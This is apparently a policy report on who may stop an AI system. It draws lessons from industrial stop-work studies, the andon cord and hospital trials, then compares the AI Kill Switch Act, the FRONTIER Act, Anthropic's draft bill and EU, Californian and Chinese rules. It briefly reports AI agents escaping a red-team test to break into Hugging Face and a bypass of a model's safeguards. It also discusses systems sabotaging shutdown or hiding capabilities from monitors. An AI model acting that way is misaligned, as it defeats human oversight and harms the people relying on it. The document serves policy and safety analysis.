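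Procedures seldom led crews to stop work. The utility required crews to complete checklists before hazardous work and to cancel the job if they couldn't meet the requirements. All but one of the crews said some items were impossible, but they went ahead because the next crew would have faced the same problem. Havinga saw only one job stopped by a checklist requirement, which was to have a rail observer for work inside a railway corridor. The operator knew about the requirement without opening the checklist, and the dispatchers could arrange an observer.

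This casts some doubt on the Chemical Safety Board's advice to rely on preset criteria. The railway rule worked because it was clear and the crew could act to make the job safer. A shutdown rule at the bank is more likely to work if it also tells the engineer where to send the customers.

The crews found it easy to stop when an alternative was available, which supports having milder options. But they had only two choices, to do the job or hand it back, and handing it back was acceptable because somebody else would finish it. When a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they carried on. A fallback service at the bank could therefore do as much as a refund switch to make the engineer willing to act, because pausing the agent would no longer leave its customers without service.

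Easy handovers can also hide a hazard. The crews told the dispatchers what the next crew would need, but said less about the problems they had run into. If forty call-centre employees each quietly pass an odd refund to a colleague, nobody may notice that the agent is faulty. The bank should record the reason for each handover in a form the engineer can count.

Both studies have serious limits. David Provan, who worked on the focus groups, acknowledges in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that his team never observed anyone deciding to stop. People in a group discussion are likely to recall dramatic cases and leave out embarrassing ones. Havinga observed real decisions, but at only one organisation, and the water crews' decisions are a poor guide to shutting down a refinery. He counted routine choices, such as avoiding noisy work at night, and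 accepted on the podcast that difficult stop decisions exist too. He also chose the topic partway through the fieldwork and later went back through his notes.

Assertiveness training has a disappointing record. Havinga and colleagues cite research in which it made people more willing to challenge superiors during exercises, but reviews of the broader programmes that included it did not find that they improved safety. Formal stop schemes can even discourage people from using them. *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017) drew on interviews with six workers in western Canada and found that the schemes brought bureaucracy and possible reprimands, so people preferred to warn a colleague informally. Six interviews are weak evidence, but the bank can easily avoid requiring a long report from anyone who presses a button.

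### The andon cord

In Toyota's factories, a worker's call for help stops the assembly line if the problem isn't solved in time. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button, which lights a numbered lamp on a signboard called an andon. The line keeps moving while a team leader comes to help. If they solve the problem before the current work cycle ends, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps running. Otherwise, it stops at the end of the cycle.

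Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), by the management consultant Mark Graban, explains that the team leader has about 5 to 30 seconds to respond after a worker pulls the cord, and that a stop affects only one segment of the line. People often describe the cord as a switch that stops the whole factory, but small stocks of unfinished cars between segments keep the others supplied for up to about ten minutes in total. Toyota UK's *Andon* describes the stop as automatic, but the company confirms in a reply to a reader that the line stops only if the problem remains.

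The delay also prevents new mistakes. Stopping the line partway through a work cycle would interrupt every other worker mid-task and might cause incorrect assembly, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute. The end of the cycle is a natural break for everyone. The cord is meant for problems that can wait a few seconds; a worker with a trapped hand needs an emergency stop instead.

Figures for how often workers pull the cord vary widely. BBC News' *The triumph of lean production* (2007) reported 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* cites 5,000 a day, from the plant's own virtual tour. That would be 25,000 over a five-day week, more than twelve times the BBC's figure. The sources may have counted different things or covered different periods. Neither figure measures how often the line stopped. Graban saw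 frequent calls for help and one stop on a visit to a Toyota plant in Japan, according to Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012).

BBC News reported that workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled the cord only twice a week, and blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The Ford and Toyota plants differed in other ways, and BBC News did not adjust for their size. Still, Ford's new plant is unlikely to have had only a thousandth as many problems as Toyota's.

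Jeffrey Liker, who has written several books on Toyota, gave Graban a fuller explanation in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). Ford had worked with former Toyota employees and created team leaders to respond when workers pulled the cord. Then its finance department began comparing the plant with another that built similar trucks without team leaders, and threatened to eliminate the role if the team leaders did not prove their value. Liker thinks the system would have worked with more time, but acknowledges he can't prove it. If he is right, Ford's workers had a well-designed control but good reason to doubt that anyone would support them for using it.

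Toyota pays team leaders to provide that support. Graban counted roughly one for every eight workers at the Japanese plant, though they also train people and improve the work. By contrast, he has seen a hospital where staff made "stop the line" reports by emailing an inbox or calling a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

The bank could give its call-centre employees a similar button for refunds that look wrong. Pressing it would hold that refund immediately because a payment, unlike an item on a conveyor, could go out before anyone inspected it. If a shift leader didn't explain or correct the problem within five minutes, refunds of that type would switch off. If 100 employees each pressed the button once a day and each call took five minutes, answering them would take more than eight hours of a leader's time. The bank would need two or three leaders on duty to avoid long waits when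 several people called at once.

### Nurses who could call for help

Hospitals have tested a similar idea in a randomised trial. A rapid-response team, or medical emergency team, is a group of critical-care staff. A ward nurse or junior doctor can call the team when a patient is getting worse, without first persuading the patient's senior doctor. This lets them get help before the patient has a cardiac arrest, instead of only watching.

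The MERIT trial, which Hillman and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2005, covered 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve introduced such a team and eleven continued as before. After the twelve had spent four months training their staff, the researchers compared the two groups for six months. Staff could call the team for signs such as a very fast pulse or low blood pressure, or simply because they were seriously worried about a patient.

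Staff called an emergency team 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new system and 3.1 times in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 in the hospitals with the system and 5.86 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial included so few hospitals that it could have missed a real benefit.

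Even with training and written criteria, staff often didn't call the team. In the hospitals with the new system, staff had called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Shearer and colleagues (2012) investigated why at a group of Australian hospitals, where staff failed to respond properly to 42% of patients with dangerous signs. In most of these cases, staff were worried and knew that the patient met the criteria for a call. In interviews, they mostly gave social and cultural reasons for not calling.

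The trial tested a package of training, criteria and a new team, so it can't show how much the right to call contributed by itself. The package made people more willing to act but did not clearly help patients. This suggests that the bank shouldn't judge its own system only by how often people press the button. It also needs to know whether they press it early enough and whether the response fixes the problem.

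### How blame delays a stop

H2Tools (2025), a hydrogen-safety resource, describes an operator at a high-risk plant who had clear authority to begin an emergency shutdown without anyone's approval. When a chemical reaction ran out of control, the operator did not begin the shutdown. The plant released flammable material, which exploded and injured people.

The operator told investigators that a supervisor should have made the decision, and that investigators had second-guessed earlier shutdowns. Reports on those shutdowns had described other ways to solve the problem while keeping the plant running. Some had suggested disciplining the operators, though the company never disciplined them.

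Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) points out that a worker who pulls the andon cord attracts attention immediately, with their station's number on the signboard. If they let a defect pass, the consequences come later and probably fall on someone else. Many workers on Deepwater Horizon seem to have feared blame too. In a safety review shortly before the accident, only 46.3% of participants said they could, without fear of reprisal, report an action that had created a risk, according to the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018).

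Blame can be added to the calculation for the bank's refund switch. Suppose the engineer cares about the bank's losses but also expects blame for acting on a false alarm, and dreads that blame as much as a loss of *k* dollars to the bank. Disabling refunds then seems better than doing nothing when

30,000 + 300,000*p* + *k*(1 − *p*) < 1,000,000*p*,

so when *p* is above (30,000 + *k*)/(700,000 + *k*). If the only control is an off switch, the engineer uses it when *p* is above (200,000 + *k*)/(1,000,000 + *k*).

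| Blame for a false alarm, *k* | Chance of a flaw needed to disable refunds | Chance needed to stop the agent, if that is the only control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20% |
| $100,000 | 16.3% | 27.3% |
| $300,000 | 33% | 38.5% |
| $1,000,000 | 60.6% | 60% |

Small penalties can produce these sums. If the engineer cares a hundredth as much about the bank's money as about their own, fear of losing a $3,000 bonus is enough to make *k* $300,000. At a 30% chance of a flaw, that engineer leaves refunds on, even though disabling them would more than halve the bank's expected loss.

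Blame also removes much of the benefit of a mild control. Without blame, the engineer would disable refunds at about a fifth of the probability needed for a full stop. If a false alarm brings the same blame whichever control the engineer used, the two thresholds move closer together. Once *k* exceeds about $850,000, the engineer never uses the refund switch, because any alarm convincing enough to justify risking the blame also justifies a full stop. Adding more settings would not fix this unless using the mild ones brought less blame.

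The bank could try to balance the incentives by blaming people for missed flaws as well. Equal blame would not be enough, because needlessly disabling refunds costs the bank $30,000, while failing to disable them when the flaw is real costs it a net $670,000. To bring the threshold back to 4.3%, the blame for a missed flaw would have to be about 22 times that for a false alarm. Such harsh punishment would give people a strong reason to hide their mistakes. It is simpler to promise that nobody will suffer for a stop made in good faith, and to keep that promise when a false stop turns out to be expensive.

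Finer controls may make this promise harder to keep, because after a full stop an investigator can always point out that disabling refunds would have been enough, much as the plant's investigators did. The bank should judge the engineer only on whether what they knew at the time met the posted threshold. If a milder control would have worked, the investigator can recommend making it easier to find without treating the stop as a mistake.

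### Evidence from AI companies

Very little direct evidence exists about how staff decide whether to stop an AI system. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have observed such decisions, or tracked how often employees pause AI systems and what happens to those employees afterwards. ISACA's poll asked whether people knew their organisation's shutdown process, not whether they would use it.

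The closest case is from June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the ExploitGym run. OpenAI's account does not show whether fear of blame or of delaying research influenced them. OpenAI's later two-week pause shows that a company can accept a disruptive stop, but not that a junior employee would feel free to order one.

The industrial evidence could overstate or understate how reluctant staff will be to stop an AI system. Pausing a software agent for ten minutes is much cheaper than shutting down a refinery, and easier to undo, so staff may be less reluctant. But the refinery workers could see a leak, whereas a false refund looks like a real one. An engineer with only a statistical warning may find it even harder to defend a stop to a sceptical manager.

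### Independence from the team that profits

If people delay because stopping the agent would hurt their own team, the bank could give that power to someone outside the team. The product owner's bonus may depend on how many customers use the agent, and the engineer may report to the product owner. A risk officer whose pay does not depend on the agent has less reason to wait.

Some workplace laws create a partly independent role of this kind. In South Australia, a trained health and safety representative can direct workers in their group to stop immediately if the danger leaves no time to consult the employer, but must consult the employer as soon as practicable afterwards (SafeWork SA, *Stopping unsafe work*). New Zealand also lets trained representatives direct workers to stop. A worker who stops must remain available for suitable alternative work, which the employer may offer until normal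 duties resume (WorkSafe New Zealand, *Who can cease work?*).

The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) reports that the US Occupational Safety and Health Act does not include stop-work authority, though many workplaces have their own programmes. The National Academies report that, after Deepwater Horizon, the Chemical Safety Board recommended giving offshore workers this authority and a way to involve the regulator in unresolved disputes. An appeal to the regulator gives workers support from outside the company, but it may come too late in an emergency.

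Outsiders also know less. Havinga and colleagues say the water crews had the power to stop largely because they had the most direct information about each job. A dispatcher in an office would have stopped some jobs needlessly and missed other hazards. An outsider may also stop work too readily because someone else has to deal with the consequences.

Suppose the bank's risk officer feels the full harm from a flaw but only a quarter of the cost of lost service. With just an off switch, the officer would stop the agent at a 5% chance of a flaw instead of the correct 20%. The refund switch would help at low probabilities. At 10%, the officer would disable only refunds, as an unbiased person would. But at 20%, the officer would stop the whole agent, which would cost the bank more than twice as much on average as disabling refunds.

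Nobody seems to have measured whether independent people make better stop decisions overall. The bank can get much of the benefit of both positions by keeping the engineer close to the system and changing who judges the engineer's stops. The risk department should review them, and the product owner should have no say in whether they affect the engineer's pay or promotion. The risk officer should keep the right to order an hour's pause in case the engineer hesitates. An overcautious pause does little harm, and the officer can't extend it without involving someone who knows more about what the agent is doing.

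## Judging a government's power to order a shutdown

The bank's risk officer can pause one agent, but a government may be able to stop the model that agent runs on for every customer in the country, and the bank can't overrule it. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and China have proposed or passed very different versions of this power. For a deployer, the most important differences are in the clauses on evidence, deadlines and expiry, which news reports often leave out.

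### Six questions to ask of any shutdown law

| Question | What to look for in the text |
|---|---|
| Who may give the order? | A named official, and whether anyone else must agree or only give advice |
| What must that person find? | Harm that has already happened or harm that is likely, and how strong the evidence has to be |
| Which actions can the order require? | Throttling, restricting and rolling back, or only stopping |
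| How far can it reach? | One account, one use, one model or everything the company runs |
| How can someone challenge it? | Who may object, how soon they get an answer, and whether the order stays in force meanwhile |
| How does it end? | An expiry date, conditions for lifting it, or neither |

The bank's own rules cover all six questions. For example, any one of three people may pause the whole agent on their own judgement, and the pause ends after an hour unless two of them extend it. A law should require stronger evidence and set longer periods because more is at stake. But if it leaves a question open, whoever is in office when the order is given will decide it.

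People use "kill switch" to mean either a company's duty to be able to stop its model or an official's power to make the company stop it. A law can create one without the other.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Some summaries misstate the bill, so the details here come from its text.

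The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the orders, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block an order.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system and offers it to others, if the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bank would not meet these conditions. An order would go to the developer of the bank's model, and the developer would have to notify the bank if practicable.

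The revenue test may miss the newest models. Under a literal reading, a model released in June 2027 has no 2026 revenue, so the bill would not cover its developer for that model until January 2028. The test might instead apply to a whole product line, such as every model behind one chatbot. CISA could settle the question when it updates the definitions, which it must do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

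#### The finding

The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of these events counts:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
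- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Most of these events need not cause harm, and the definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very broad. If the bank's agent began paying refunds to get better ratings from customers, it would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal.

In another way the requirement is strict, because the incident must already have happened. Officials can't use this power just because they expect a disaster. The power would probably not have authorised the June suspension of Fable 5, which followed the discovery of a way around the model's safeguards.

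The bill also might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that preceded it. A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The Secretary could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and an unreleased model earns no revenue. To cover a repeat of the incident, CISA's rules would need to address both problems.

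#### The actions

CISA would have to require some controls and would only have to consider requiring others:

| Control | Must the company be able to use it? |
|---|---|
| Throttle the system | Only if CISA decides to require it |
| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use | Yes |
| Disable or restrict one capability | Only if CISA decides to require it |
| Stop inference (running the model to produce answers) | Yes |
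| End users' access | Yes |
| Move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version | Only if CISA decides to require it |
| Shut the system down | Yes |

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), blurs this distinction by stating that developers would have to maintain the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" their systems. In the bill's text, throttling is part of a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" that CISA must consider. The phrase resembles the title of O'Brien and colleagues' paper.

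The bill requires an order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Its list of possible actions is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could order a company to throttle a model or disable its ability to run code. But if CISA had not required these controls, the company might not have built them, and the Secretary could then only order account suspensions or a full shutdown. CISA could prevent this by requiring the milder controls in its first set of rules.

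The proportionality rule covers the incident but not the harm that stopping the system would cause. CISA must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the Secretary has no explicit duty to consider it again before giving an order.

The bill does more to preserve the model. A company that receives an order must keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating data, so the shutdown can be reversed. The government must then verify that the company has complied.

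#### Challenging and ending an order

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and failing to answer counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

The Secretary's review could therefore take a week. If the bank had no fallback service, losing its agent for that week would cost it $1.4 million. The bank could not use either procedure itself, because only the company that received the order may use them.

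The bill doesn't limit how long an order lasts, set conditions for lifting it or require the Secretary to review it once the danger has passed. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident and the order, but doesn't need its approval. A model could stay off indefinitely unless the Secretary lifted the order or a court intervened. Adding an expiry date for orders would be the simplest improvement to the bill.

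#### Penalties and current status

A company that breaks the rules could pay up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the emergency provisions, such as by defying an order. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the higher figure as a penalty per violation, which understates the penalty for a violation that lasts more than a day. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

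The smallest company covered by the bill earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher penalty is about 15 times its daily revenue. But a developer earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to pay the penalty and keep the model running. For that company, the Secretary's power to ask the Attorney General to seek a court order would matter more than the fine.

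In late November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that people following the negotiations thought the only bill that could pass before 2027 was a different one, from three senators. If the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't pass before the session ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lieu would then be better placed to promote it, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

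### A bill with expiry dates

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the same month, addresses all six questions more fully. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from one of a few causes, such as the model helping with a weapon or evading its developer's control.

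These figures are five to ten times those in the AI Kill Switch Act, but the Secretary of Commerce could act before anyone was hurt. The power also covers a company's development and internal use of a model, so it could apply to a model the company has not released.

An order could apply to particular people, purposes or means of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. For instance, the Secretary could stop a model from running code for anonymous customers without restricting the bank's agent. California's driverless-car regulator gained the power to impose a similar range of restrictions this year.

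Orders come in two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but must first give the company a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can continue only if the Secretary makes a new finding based on the current facts. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the danger has passed.

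The company can ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order. Until a final order is issued, the company can challenge the provisional one in court only by arguing that the law is unconstitutional. A mistaken provisional order could therefore last more than twice as long as the suspension of Fable 5. At the bank, 45 days without an agent or a fallback would cost $9 million.

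The time limits resemble the one on the bank's pause, but the FRONTIER Act is weaker in one respect because the official who gave the order also decides whether to renew it.

### Anthropic's draft and the question of going to court first

Anthropic has proposed that a judge decide whether the government can suspend a model. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic circulated it in Congress. The draft describes a catastrophe much as the FRONTIER Act does. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove that the risk was foreseeable and imminent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency or official could suspend a model.

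According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

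*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement defending the court's role by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency and to guard against abuse, and he accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on any other official suspending a model. Anthropic plans to revise the wording on state laws and says it is open to discussing the standard of proof. Mowshowitz replied that dangerous models have to be taken down before the argument takes place, because some AI disasters cannot be undone.

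The better order depends on the strength of the evidence and the speed of the court. Suppose a dangerous flaw would do $100 million of harm a day, and taking the model down would cost its developer and customers $30 million a day. By the rule for the bank's alarms, the government should stop the model first if the chance of a real flaw is above 30%. The costs of a five-day court case would then be:

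| Chance that the flaw is real | Leave the model running for five days | Stop it for five days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | $150 million |
| 30% | $150 million | $150 million |
| 50% | $250 million | $150 million |

Going to court before stopping a system leads to lower expected losses than stopping it first when the evidence is weak, but higher ones when the evidence is strong. Most of that difference would disappear if a judge could issue a temporary order within hours. Mowshowitz notes that US workplace-safety law already lets officials obtain such an order from a court without first notifying the employer. If the harm would be permanent, as it could be if a system helped with a biological weapon, a chance of harm far below 30% would justify stopping the system first.

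Requiring a judge's agreement also has the weakness of any rule that requires two signatures to halt a system, because the judge may know too little to recognise a real danger. Some of Anthropic's caution probably comes from its experience of the June order. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that a capricious government has targeted.

### Europe, California and China

The EU's AI Act gives the people who use an AI system part of the power to stop it. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that a human overseer can stop them safely. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which covers most of what the bank's engineer needs for real authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend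 its own use.

National authorities can order a provider to correct a system, withdraw it from sale or recall it within 15 working days or less. If the provider fails to act, the authorities can restrict or ban the system in their own country. The European Commission can overrule a national measure that it finds unjustified.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The bank's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that decided who gets a loan would be.

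The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models such as the one the bank rents, and has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are graded, but they suit investigations lasting weeks better than an emergency lasting hours.

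California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train, required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", the strongest control. This meant stopping a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. The bill did not require developers to be able to throttle a model or disable one capability. It gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly, but the state attorney general could sue a developer that broke its rules, as reported in the Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024).

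Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later and focuses on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

China divides these powers among several rules. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop producing it and improve the model. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn the user, limit the functions available to them, or suspend or ban them. Regulators can order a provider to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. In 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a voluntary guide that sorts generative-AI incidents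 into four levels of severity and advises how to respond to them.

The strongest emergency power is much less precise. China's Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council, the country's cabinet, to approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region during a major security emergency. The government could use this power to disconnect a city from a dangerous model, but other services in that city might also lose their connections.

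| Law or bill | Who decides | What they must find | Range of possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has happened | Graded, but companies may have built only account suspensions and full stops |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A catastrophic risk is imminent | Graded by person, purpose, means of access or missing safeguard |
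| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A catastrophic risk is imminent | Reports describe only blocking a model's release or use |
| EU AI Act | National authorities, or the Commission for general-purpose models | A breach of the rules or a serious risk | Graded, from correction to recall |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A court, at the attorney general's request | A breach of the bill's duties | Broad, since full shutdown was the only stop that developers had to build |
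| China's rules | Regulators, or the State Council in an emergency | A serious or uncorrected violation, or a major emergency | Suspension of a service, or limits on communications across a region |

### Harm to services that depend on the model

An order against one developer affects thousands of deployers on the same day. A bank that uses the developer's system may have planned to switch to another supplier, but so may everyone else. If two developers each served half the market and an order stopped one, the other would have to handle twice its usual traffic. A fallback that worked in the bank's tests might then be too slow to use.

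A shutdown can disrupt services that depend on the model, which is a good reason to prefer graded orders but a weak reason to deny the government any shutdown power. A dangerous model can also damage those services, and deployers need a fallback for ordinary failures anyway. CISA could reduce the disruption by requiring developers to help customers move to a backup or an earlier version, which the AI Kill Switch Act lists among the measures to consider. An order could also give essential services a few hours longer than other customers, provided the flaw did not affect them.

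### Political misuse

A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company it dislikes, or threaten to issue one to win a concession. One reason to worry is that the Trump administration recently sought to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Security Boulevard's *AI governance by terms of service is not governance at all* (2026) reports that a court doubted that the government had the legal authority for this designation or had followed a fair procedure.

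Officials can act this way without a new law. A June executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic's models. The Cato Institute complained that the government gave no public explanation.

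For this reason, Mowshowitz would rather the government use a formal power that companies can quickly challenge than issue improvised orders. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also require the Secretary to publish final orders, with sensitive details removed.

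Even that clause applies only when the catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason. The letter suspending Fable 5 cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a future official could give a similar reason to avoid the expiry dates and the hearing.

The AI Kill Switch Act offers less protection. It adds a power without limiting any existing one, and its broad definition of loss of control would give a hostile official many grounds for an order. Companies would also have to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identified as likely to break the law or even the company's own terms of service. The text does not clearly oblige a company to act on such a request unless an incident has led to an order, but a company that feared a shutdown might comply anyway.

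### Officials who know less than the company

A Secretary of Homeland Security probably could not judge whether an AI system has hidden a capability from its monitors. Like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, the Secretary would probably follow someone else's recommendation. It might come from the developer, which has an interest in the answer, or from a competitor that reports the problem.

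The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials demand documents and testimony, but it relies heavily on companies to report their own incidents. The 15-day reporting deadline is too long for emergencies. OpenAI's staff linked the company's agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. If the bill had been in force and had covered the incident, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, more than three weeks after the break-in began.

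The FRONTIER Act uses independent evaluators to fill this gap. The largest developers would have to give a licensed evaluator continuing access to their records, systems and staff. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Anthropic's draft also includes evaluators and a 72-hour deadline, but its evaluators would only need to register. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects that evaluators without licensing standards would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

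Better information would make orders more accurate but could slow them down. A 72-hour deadline is reasonable when a new model shows unexpected skill with dangerous chemicals, but it is far too long when agents are already breaking into other companies. The developer has to stop those agents itself.

### Models that nobody can recall

An order to a developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. SB 1047 therefore limited its full shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that host an open-weight model for others if they earn enough from it, but it exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. A criminal running a copy on private machines probably wouldn't obey an order anyway.

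Shutting down an American service would do little good if a freely available model could do the same damage. This problem is growing as open models improve. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a debate over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which are catching up with the leading American ones.

A government can act before a developer releases a model's weights, which is one advantage of the FRONTIER Act's power over models in development. It can also order large hosting companies to stop offering a released model, which would cut off most customers but not a determined attacker. Shutdown orders remain useful for the most capable models as long as their developers keep the weights to themselves.

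*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes putting the control in the hardware instead, by adding security features to advanced AI chips. For example, a chip could need a digital licence that its maker or a regulator renewed periodically, and would no longer work fully if the licence expired. This resembles the bank's plan to renew its agent's credentials every minute. The researchers argue that such features would not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors.

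Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected the idea in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to attack and would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since it would lose sales if foreign customers feared that the US government could turn off their computers. But the security objection is sound, because anyone who stole the keys for issuing licences could disable chips in hospitals and banks.

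A chip switch is also a coarse control because it stops everything running on a machine. A regulator may not know which machines hold copies of the dangerous model. The switch would not work on chips already in use unless their makers could add it through a software update.

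## Deciding who may restart, and testing the arrangement

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in one evening but needed the government's agreement to switch it on again. The bank should also separate permission to pause its agent from permission to restart it, because restarting requires much stronger evidence. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw that affects every conversation is above 5%. The engineer can therefore pause the agent on slight evidence that something is wrong, but whoever restarts it should be at least 95% sure that it has no such flaw.

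Whoever is deciding on a restart also has time to ask for a second opinion. Ten minutes of discussion costs about $1,400 while the agent is paused, and up to $27,800 if it is running with the flaw. Whether to restart may become the main decision left to people if companies automate their emergency stops, as Axios reports OpenAI wants to do for severe problems.

### One lock for each worker

American factories have separated stopping a machine from restarting it for decades. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule from the US workplace-safety regulator, protects people who repair or clean machines that might start unexpectedly. Before reaching inside, a worker turns the machine off, disconnects it from its power source, puts a lock on the switch or valve and checks that the machine has no power. Each lock identifies its owner, and normally only that worker may remove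 it. If five people are working on the machine, it has five locks and can't start until all five are removed.

Pressing a stop button does not count as cutting off the power, because a button only controls a circuit and doesn't physically block the energy. If the switch that does cut the power can't be locked, workers may attach a tag that warns others not to start the machine. OSHA cautions that tags can create a false sense of security.

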